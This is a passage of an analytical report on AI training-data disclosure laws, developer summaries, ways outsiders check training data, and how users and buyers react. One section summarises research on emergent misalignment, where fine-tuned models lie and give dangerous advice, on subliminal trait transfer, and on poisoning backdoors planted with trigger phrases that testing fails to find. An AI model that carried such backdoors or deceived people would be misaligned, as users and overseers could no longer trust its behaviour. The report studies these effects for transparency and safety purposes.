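The template's request for the most-crawled domains got the weakest response. As of August, no developer had named any of the websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the auditors found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries. This is partly because the template is unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it was unclear how developers should measure the amount of content, and whether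 they should work out the top 10% separately for each type of data, such as text or images, or for all types together. Developers could still have named domains using either method.

OpenAI and xAI listed kinds of sites instead, and their lists are almost the same. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) both mention research repositories, patent and technical sources, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals", in that order. They also describe the languages in the data with an identical sentence, so one company probably adapted the other's text or both started from the same draft. Readers can't use these phrases to tell the two models' data apart.

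Many developers also hedged. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter out illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" was from before a given date. OpenAI's screening measures "may include" hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the company did these things for the model in question. xAI was more definite about its filters, but the auditors pointed out that it didn't mention child sexual abuse material.

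Mistral left out the names of its crawlers. Website owners need those names because they block crawlers individually, in a file called robots.txt.

The table pairs each gap with the food loophole it most resembles.

| Gap in AI summaries | Closest food loophole | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| No summary for a model that needs one | A company sells an ingredient without a safety determination | Mostly, but anyone can notice a missing summary, whereas a missing safety file is invisible |
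| A summary that is hard to find | A QR code in place of the word "bioengineered" | Yes |
| One document for several models | "Contains one or more of the following" oils | Partly, because the cracker maker has to name every oil it might use |
| Common Crawl without a version | "Vegetable fat" on Brazilian labels | Yes, because the name is too general to settle whether the unwanted thing is there |
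| Kinds of website instead of domain names | "Artificial flavor" for forty chemicals | In effect, but food law allows the collective name and the EU template asks for the domains |
| "May use" or "may include" | "May contain peanuts" | No, because a bakery can't predict accidental traces, whereas a developer can find out which filters it ran |
| No crawler name | None | No, because food makers buy their ingredients and the sellers know who bought them |

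Two of the main GRAS loopholes, withdrawing a notice and choosing one's own expert panel, have no counterpart in AI training data summaries, because developers don't submit the summaries for evaluation before publishing them and the summaries contain no safety judgement.

### OpenAI's summary for California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 250 words long and covers every system the company offers in California, from chatbots to image generators. Its first paragraph lists the sources as public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. Apart from the mention of synthetic data, the list is almost word for word what OpenAI wrote about GPT-5 in August 2025, before the California law took effect.

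In the rest of its disclosure, OpenAI gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, without a figure for each type. It says the data "may be protected by copyright" and "may include personal information". OpenAI has collected web data since about 2018, so the data almost certainly includes copyrighted material. The law also requires developers to say whether they bought or licensed their datasets, but OpenAI says only that it partners with third parties to get access to data.

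OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, but it released GPT-3, which it trained largely on web text, in 2020. The 2021 date presumably applies only to datasets behind the systems the law covers, those released since the start of 2022. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

ChatGPT users can learn from the document that OpenAI trains on their content unless they opt out, and where to opt out. But an author can't find out anything about a particular book or website, and a business choosing between two OpenAI models can't find out how their data differ. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the document with Anthropic's, which has numbered entries and explains each topic in more detail. Neither company names a dataset. Goodwin expected other developers to model their documents on these two, since many had been waiting for the leading companies to go first.

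OpenAI disclosed more under the EU rules, which give developers a form to fill in. For GPT-5.5 it named its crawler, GPTBot, said the crawling ran from roughly 2018 to December 2025, and reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images and a million hours each of audio and video. It also said it had used GPT-5.4 to generate some of the data and had paid professionals to write examples of office work.

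But OpenAI also avoided straightforward answers to two of the form's questions. Developers are supposed to tick yes or no for whether they have signed licences with copyright owners. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote that it has broad partnerships that may include access to archives. It also answered "no" on whether it had trained on users' conversations with the model, then "yes" for its other products, including ChatGPT. The "no" is defensible, since users could not have talked to GPT-5.5 before it existed, but a reader who stopped there would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on any user conversations.

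### The summary for Apertus 1.5

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers a later version of Apertus, released in July. The eight-page summary names 18 large public datasets, six each for text, audio and images, along with their licences. The institute puts the amount of text at 17 trillion tokens and links to a full list of the datasets it used for the main stage of training.

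The recipe blog's owner can learn much more from this document. One of the 18 datasets is FineWeb-2, a filtered selection of Common Crawl pages that anyone can download and search. The institute says it removed the pages of websites that had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025, including pages collected as far back as 2013. The blog's old recipes shouldn't be in the data if it blocked those crawlers in 2024, but they might be if it did so in 2026, because the institute used the same list of blocked sites for the new version.

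A careful reader can spot a possible mistake in what the institute published. It writes that it excluded data under "sharealike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms, but it lists a partly sharealike licence for People's Speech, one of its speech datasets. The institute says it used only the compliant parts of two other datasets with mixed licences, and it may have done the same here without saying so. Readers couldn't find a mistake like this in OpenAI's summary, because it names no dataset with a licence to compare.

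The Apertus document also has serious gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for using crawlers and synthetic data but gave none of the details requested in the template about either. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* notes the omission about crawlers. The lab's grades for the document are inconsistent, with a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness in its overall list but a C and a C+ on its detailed evaluation page. The lower grades seem closer to the lab's method, under which a developer that says it used crawlers and leaves the rest of the section blank should lose many points.

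Readers learn far more from the named datasets than from the size ranges. OpenAI, xAI and the Swiss institute all ticked the top range for text. Kieran Maynard, who keeps a database of the summaries, also found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the ranges often group very different models together, while the yes-or-no questions about sources do show differences between developers.

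### Why developers say so little

In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. This was a weak excuse, because the European Commission had published the template on 24 July 2025 and the Apertus team, with far fewer lawyers, had completed a summary by 1 September.

xAI gives a more serious reason in its lawsuit against California. It argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, xAI's filing says, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, as PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports. Other developers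 seem to share the concern. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites Goodwin's view that companies regard how they select and treat data as core intellectual capital, and fear that detailed disclosures would help rivals copy their methods.

By contrast, Open Future thinks the big developers all train on essentially the same public data, so a list of the most-crawled domains would look much the same for every company and reveal no secrets. It thinks developers were waiting for someone else to publish first and were reluctant to admit how similar their sources were. Open Future presents this as a plausible guess, and nobody outside the companies can test it without the lists.

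Both arguments may be partly right, because they concern different data. A dataset that a company has bought or built could well be worth hiding, and the EU template already allows for that. Secrecy is a poorer explanation for not saying which version of Common Crawl a company used, since every competitor can download Common Crawl for free.

Copyright is the other likely reason. In December 2025 Mark Gray, copyright policy counsel for OpenAI, urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Gray pointed to OpenAI's growing cooperation with publishers, including a contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts help the publishers that sign them, but not authors who suspect that OpenAI used their books without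 permission.

The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. A developer that named one could give plaintiffs evidence against it, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer general terms. The Apertus team, which says it chose only data with permissive licences, faced much less legal risk in naming its datasets.

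## Whether outsiders can check a summary or learn from it how a model behaves

The AI Accountability Lab's grades don't show whether a developer's summary is true. To check that, an outsider would have to compare the summary with the training data or find traces of the data in the finished model. Shen and colleagues argue that the law doesn't give outsiders enough access to make the comparison and that methods for finding traces are not yet reliable.

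### Three gaps and five levels of disclosure

In their Stanford paper, Shen and colleagues sort the failings of data transparency laws into three gaps. The specification gap is the difference between the information a law requires and the information needed to meet its goal. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what companies publish, including whether it is accurate. An impact gap remains if accurate disclosures neither change developers' practices nor help the public understand AI.

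To measure the specification gap, they rank disclosures by how close each one lets an outsider get to the data. The table applies their levels to the case of a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book.

| Level | What the outsider gets | What the novelist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data | That the data include books |
| 1b | A description of how the developer obtained the data | That the developer licensed some books |
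| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about single documents | Whether the book is in the data |
| 2b | Part of the data | Whether the book is in that part |
| 2c | All of the data | Whether the book is there, and in what form |

The novelist needs level 2a, but California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act provide only level 1. Under AB 2013, the novelist may learn that the data include copyrighted works, but not whether the book is one of them. Shen and colleagues found no law that requires yes-or-no answers about single documents. They attribute the California law's vagueness partly to lobbying, since legislators reduced the bill's original requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary".

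The EU template is a little more useful than its level of detail suggests, because the novelist can search any public dataset the developer names. However, finding the book there wouldn't prove that the developer had kept it in the training data.

Readers with other goals need different levels of detail. A general statement is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a developer used personal data. A hospital that wants to know whether the data represent its patients would need a large random sample or the whole dataset.

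Even with yes-or-no answers, the novelist would have to trust the developer's "no", because only someone with access to the data could check it. The developer would also have to decide whether a translation of the book, a copy full of scanning errors, or a review that quotes three pages counts as a match. In one copyright case against OpenAI, a court let the plaintiffs inspect training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searched for exact phrases would miss translations and paraphrases.

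### Looking for traces in the model

A laboratory can test a jar of sauce for peanut because the protein is still in it. Training a model, by contrast, adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and most texts leave no trace that anyone can read back. Outsiders therefore have to infer what went into the model from its behaviour.

One method, membership inference, uses a model's tendency to predict text from its training data slightly better than new text. The tester measures how well the model predicts each word of a passage and concludes that the passage was in the training data if the predictions are unusually good. Researchers usually score such a test by the probability that it ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it. A perfect test scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

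*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) evaluated six published tests for whether a model was trained on a given passage. It used models whose developers had released both the training data and its order, so that copies from partway through training could be tested on passages they had already seen and passages that came later. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, no test did significantly better than chance.

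Earlier studies had reported much better results, partly because of a flaw in their design. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as the comparison. Wang and colleagues cite a simple program that used only the words each article contained, not the model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, so a test could score well on this benchmark just by recognising old articles.

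Stronger tests exist, but they are expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many models of their own for comparison and still scored below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider would struggle to do the same for a leading commercial model.

Fine-tuning data can be easier to detect. In *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), researchers quizzed fine-tuned models about the contents of their data and scored 0.841 on the hardest dataset. Detection worked better on smaller datasets, so the insurance company's two thousand letters might be easier to detect than a web page among billions.

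Medical records have proved harder to identify as training data. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a standard test scored 0.54. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the records outside the training data, it flagged only 1.46% of those inside. Given 10,000 records of each kind, it would flag 146 correctly and 100 wrongly, so only about 59% of its flags would be right.

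### What would convince a court

A novelist who sued over training would need to show how often the test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on a book. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), an outsider normally can't calculate this. The novelist would have to know how well the same model would have predicted the book without training on it, and no such version of the model exists.

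Authors can get round the problem by preparing in advance. Suppose the recipe blog's owner picks one string of characters at random from a million possible strings and hides it in a post before any developer collects the page. A model that wasn't trained on the post would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving that string the highest probability of the million. The method doesn't work for pages that developers have already collected, and developers may strip out such strings. It also requires the model's probabilities for each string, which commercial services often don't reveal.

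Testing more material helps as well. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) reports that tests on single recordings were unreliable, but weak signals from a whole collection could add up to significant evidence. A musician might therefore be able to show that a developer used a catalogue, but not that it used any particular song.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a test may seem sound when one owner uses it but lead to false accusations when many owners try it on the same model. If a test has a 1% false positive rate and 10,000 owners whose websites were not used in training run it, about 100 of them will get a false positive.

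### Getting a model to recite its training data

Extraction gives much stronger evidence than membership inference, because the model reproduces a long passage of the text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered nearly word for word.

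| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The famous novel was unusual. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text. Models are more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in their training data, so a novelist with few readers would probably recover little even if the developer had trained on the book.

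Researchers also disagree about how long a matching passage has to be. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, who also worked on the Ahmed study, criticises another paper that claimed to recover up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning. That paper counted matches as short as five words, so "at the end of the" would qualify. The researchers also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained, which made chance matches more likely. Cooper accepts that some matches of hundreds of words were genuine, but published the criticism because people considering lawsuits wanted to use the other paper as evidence.

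Even a long match shows only that the text got into the model. It doesn't show whether the developer bought the book, took it from a pirate site or collected chapters that fans had posted online. Questioning a model also can't reveal whether an author gave permission.

### Why absence is harder to prove

A developer's list can name data that the developer didn't use or leave out data that it did. Omissions are harder to find, because an outsider has to guess what is missing before testing for it.

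A model's failure to reproduce a text is also weak evidence that it wasn't trained on it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so the 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than what it had memorised. A model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it. A negative peanut test is more useful, because it shows that any peanut protein in the sample is below the level the laboratory can detect. Sugar from genetically modified beets is a closer comparison, since refining removes the material a laboratory would look for.

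Developers could make it easier to check that a work was not in the training data by keeping better records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic log that the developer creates during training and can't secretly rewrite. A verifier could use it to check whether a given sample was in the training data. The full protection requires access to the training data as well as the model, so it would suit an official auditor better than a novelist. Such methods are also at an early stage. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving what it produced, because training is long and involves many random steps. Shen and colleagues add that cryptographic checks depend on exact matches, so a copy with a few altered words would count as a different document.

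Some organisations would find their own data hard to trace. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), Wang, Groth and their colleagues interviewed 14 people in the EU who work on machine learning systems or their legal compliance, mostly in fields such as banking, health and auditing. The interviewees described data passing through many separate tools and teams, which made it hard to follow. The interviews don't show that the largest AI developers have the same trouble, but a developer that can't trace its data could publish an incorrect summary without meaning to mislead.

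### Three experiments on what data do to a model

Three experiments from 2025 suggest that readers often couldn't tell how a model behaves even from a complete and accurate list of its training data, which would limit the list's usefulness.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

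Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on almost the same insecure code mostly did not have it either when the user had asked for the code to teach a security class. The model seems to have learned from the implied intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers in Meta's Llama 3.3 from zero to 40.7%.

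Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers, fine-tuned a "student" model on them, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

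In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences for each animal. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's parameters instead of training a small add-on, a common method known as LoRA that takes less compute. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during fine-tuning, with wolves appearing in only 12.9% of answers.

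Subliminal learning also works best when the teacher and student come from the same original model, so a developer that trains on a competitor's output runs less risk. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the effect is not limited to text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, among the ordinary training documents. They wanted the models to write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

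The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. In a related experiment, the team found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect of planted documents. But when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

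The table shows what a training-data summary would probably tell a reader about each dataset.

| Data | Likely entry in a summary | What the reader would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 pieces of insecure code | "Source code" | That the code was unsafe and the user had not been warned |
| 10,000 number sequences | "Synthetic data", plus the name of the model that produced them in the EU | What instructions the teacher had received |
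| 250 planted documents | Nothing, or "web pages" | That someone had planted them, and the trigger phrase |

The EU template requires developers to name a public dataset above a 3% threshold, which is nearly 19,000 times the planted documents' share of the data.

### Dose and harm

The food comparison is weakest here. Toxicologists can use tests on rats to set a limit for people, a rough method that links a listed amount of an additive to a risk. No comparable rule links a category of training data to a model's behaviour.

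One difficulty is that an effect may not grow steadily with the amount of data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations in different proportions, then asked them to format their answers like computer code, which resembled the training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a fifth of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when nine-tenths was. For some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate proportion of insecure code.

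Harmless-looking data can also have harmful effects. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary examples chosen for how they would change it. Attempts to make the model answer harmful requests then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists and maths questions, and none contained anything harmful.

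The type of behaviour is also hard to foresee. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. In subliminal learning, the student may not even pick up the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a different trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of 900 comparisons. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

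Toxicology also has gaps. Nobody has established what in Daily Harvest's lentil product made people ill, and a dose of one substance that is safe alone can become unsafe alongside another. But people's bodies resemble one another far more than AI models do, so a result from one food study is more likely to hold for other people than a result from a study of one AI model is to hold for other models.

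Researchers are beginning to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data through data attribution. They calculate how each training example would change the model's internal numbers, then look for examples that push the model in the same direction as its harmful answers do. Reddy and colleagues tried this on two models fine-tuned on insecure code and scored how often the method ranked an insecure example above a secure one, with 0.5 again meaning chance. The method scored 0.865 on a Mistral model but only 0.604 on a Qwen model.

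A developer could use data attribution to clean its data before training. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight chips, and removing the most suspect fifth of them reduced the success of one kind of attack by up to 22%. But the method requires the examples themselves, so nobody can apply it to a summary.

A list of training data may be better at showing what a model can't do. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so without disclosure. The argument is plausible, since a model that has never seen specialist material should know less about it. But checking this would take a precise account of what the developer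 removed, and AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary that mentions any cleaning of the data.

### Testing the model instead

If a data list predicts behaviour so poorly, testing the model may seem better. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model questions, which anyone with access to it could have done without seeing the data. Tests also reflect what the developer did after collecting the data, such as safety training, which a data list leaves out.

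But tests reveal only the behaviour that their questions bring out. Dubiński and colleagues found that when questions didn't ask for code-like formatting, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even with 90% insecure code in its fine-tuning data, so a safety report based on those questions would have looked almost perfect. Some models still misbehaved in response to code-related cues after further fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. In the planted-document experiment, a tester who didn't know the trigger phrase would have been very unlikely to find it.

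Test results also depend on choices that readers may not notice. Many studies of emergent misalignment use fewer than about fifty questions and have another AI model grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues warn that the measured rate can change with the questions, the grader and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They used 3,202 test items and two graders to reduce this effect.

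Testers who know what is in the training data can choose better questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A tester who had seen the recipes would have known to ask about fish, but one who had read only the word "recipes" in a summary would have had no reason to.

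## Whether users, buyers and regulators act on training data disclosure

A training-data summary can be useful even if it is a poor guide to a model's behaviour, as long as somebody acts on it. A user could pick a different chatbot, a company could refuse to buy a model, an author could sue, and a regulator could demand a better document. Authors, researchers and the EU's AI Office have acted on information about training data, or on the lack of it. Most of the evidence about ordinary users is about their stated opinions rather than their actions.

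### What users say

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports a survey of 100 students, of whom 74% named training data as a source of bias in AI, more than named algorithms (58%) or a lack of human oversight (56%). Asked what would help, 71% chose cleaner and more representative data and 70% chose regular audits. Making AI's outputs more transparent was the least popular of the five remedies, at 52%. The students seem to have wanted the data fixed more than they wanted an explanation, though making outputs more transparent isn't the same as publishing a list of data sources.

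In 2021 the computer scientists Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt showed people descriptions of the training data of several imaginary AI systems, and found that the descriptions could change how trustworthy people thought the systems were. Newer experiments have mostly tested broader kinds of transparency.

*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) studied whether people in Switzerland would donate their data, such as conversations with a chatbot, to an open-source civic AI project. Some participants saw a label, modelled loosely on the Dataset Nutrition Label, that covered the model's data sources, the institution behind it, its privacy protections and how it produced its answers. The label also stated that the project complied with Swiss data protection law. Because the label combined these items, the experiment can't show which one people responded to. Donating data is also a different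 decision from choosing which model to use.

*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants imagined sharing personal information with a human expert, an opaque AI or a transparent one. People who trusted AI more were more willing to share with it, and this link was about twice as strong for the transparent AI (coefficient 0.49) as for the opaque one (0.24, not statistically significant at the usual threshold). Transparency may therefore have helped people who already trusted AI to act on that trust, but the coefficients don't show that it made people more willing to share overall.

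*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) came closer to measuring behaviour, although the labels it tested had nothing to do with training data. The experiment used a sycophantic AI, meaning one that tells users what they want to hear. A label that only identified the system as an AI made no significant difference to how people saw it. A label that disclosed the sycophancy lowered people's moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations. In a ranking by trust, a typical person who saw that label would be about 43rd from the bottom among 100 people who saw no label. The labels had little effect, however, on how susceptible people were to the AI's advice. A list of datasets would probably have even less influence than a label that discloses a model's fault.

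None of these experiments tracked which AI system people used afterward, and people can respond more strongly in a study than in daily life, as they did to calorie counts on menus.

### Privacy labels in app stores

App store privacy labels are the closest counterpart to a training-data summary that ordinary people come across. Apple has required developers to provide them since December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. A developer fills in a form about the data its app collects, such as location or contacts, and the store turns the answers into a standard label. When Apple's labels first appeared, they carried a note that Apple had not verified the information.

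Shoppers can easily miss an app's privacy label, since it is well down the app's page. Those who read it may learn little from it. For a 2022 paper, Shikun Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 24 iPhone users in depth and found that they struggled with the label's structure and with unfamiliar terms. The interviews don't show what share of shoppers read the labels.

Download figures suggest the labels still had an effect. Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared the iPhone version of each app with its Android version, which had no label at the time. After the label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14% relative to the Android version. The fall was larger for apps that collected more data and for apps that were easy to replace, as one would expect if people were reading the labels. But Apple was tightening other privacy rules on iPhones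 in the same period, so the labels may not account for the whole fall.

This behaviour was measured, but the labels that produced it were often wrong. Simon Koch and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig opened 1,687 iPhone apps and recorded what they sent over the internet. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't list. The true figure was probably higher, because the researchers didn't log in or tap anything. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. This is weaker evidence, since developers wrote both documents and either could be wrong.

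Koch's team could catch undeclared transfers because an app has to send its data from the user's own phone. An author reading a training-data summary has no similar way to check it. One in six app labels was wrong even though outsiders could check them, so it would be unwise to assume that training-data summaries are more accurate. Large AI developers do face bigger fines than most app makers, which may make them more careful.

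### Business and public buyers

A company that builds on a model has more reason than a casual user to ask about the model's training data, because the company could inherit a legal problem or a bias. Public bodies have started to put such questions into their purchasing rules. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy language models to ask for standard documents describing the model, such as a model card, system card or data card. These cards can summarise how a developer trained a model without listing the data sources. In the European Union, a group of public buyers has drafted voluntary template clauses for AI contracts, updated in 2025, which include duties on how the supplier of a high-risk system manages its data.

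Advisers also encourage private buyers to take an interest. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, from a company that sells AI compliance services, tells organisations that rely on advanced models to follow the EU's enforcement closely. Such advice doesn't show how many buyers have turned down a model because of its training-data summary.

Many business customers have a substitute for disclosure. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain paying customers against copyright claims, and Google's promise explicitly covered claims about its training data. A publisher with that guarantee doesn't need to know whether a model was trained on pirated novels, because the developer has agreed to cover the cost if somebody sues. The guarantee doesn't help buyers worried about bias or security, and it usually comes with conditions.

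Adobe has marketed Firefly, its image generator, as safe for commercial use because it trained the model on licensed and public-domain pictures. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney, a rival whose data sources were in dispute. The images came from Adobe's own stock library, which accepted AI-generated work. Customers who had chosen Firefly for its clean data learned about this from journalists. The AI Accountability Lab's audit gave Firefly's summary a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness, one of the better results among large companies.

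### A base model that the seller left out

Buyers of a fine-tuned product may not know whose model it is built on. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, a popular tool that writes computer code, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as evidence of its own research. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer known as Fynn had sent Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that shows what passes between an application and a server. One request contained an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

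Cursor confirmed this after users pressed it for an explanation. Lee Robinson, one of its vice presidents, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor then described in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) how it had trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large mix of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards successful attempts.

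Moonshot's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently in commercial products. Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot first raised concerns about a breach, then confirmed that Cursor had permission through a partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts the model. Cursor therefore left its customers uninformed without necessarily breaking its agreement with the supplier.

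If Robinson is right that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the computing and Cursor for three-quarters, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had used on the original. That is about nine times the EU's one-third threshold, so Cursor would probably have owed a public summary naming Kimi K2.5 as the original model. The AI Accountability Lab's December lists of published and missing summaries include neither Composer nor any Moonshot model. A small research group compiled the lists, and the omissions show how easily a fine-tuned product can escape notice.

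Customers and developers criticised Cursor on Reddit and LinkedIn, according to Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash After Revealing Its Coding Model Was Built On Moonshot*. Online complaints don't measure how many people cancelled. In June, Cursor said it served 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Amplifying's profile of the company. That makes a mass departure by large customers look unlikely, but the figure is Cursor's own. Without a comparable figure from before March, we can't tell whether some left.

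Cursor's later conduct also suggests that customers tolerated the base model. Composer 2.5, released in May, is again built on Moonshot's work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and cost less than a leading OpenAI model. The embarrassment in March led Cursor to disclose the base this time, which outsiders had been able to identify for themselves, but the article still lists the data Cursor added in its own training as undisclosed.

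Politicians reacted more formally than customers did. On 29 April the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) wrote to Michael Truell, the head of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, about a joint investigation into the security risks of Chinese AI models in American software. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that the committees asked how the company had chosen its models and what it had discussed with their Chinese developers. Airbnb received a similar letter, even though its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model.

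### Authors, researchers and named datasets

Rights holders have acted on disclosure more than anyone else, and they have done so when a developer named a specific dataset. The best-known example is Books3, the text of roughly 197,000 books from a pirate library, which the independent developer Shawn Presser released in 2020. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, included Books3 in the Pile, a large free collection of text for training language models.

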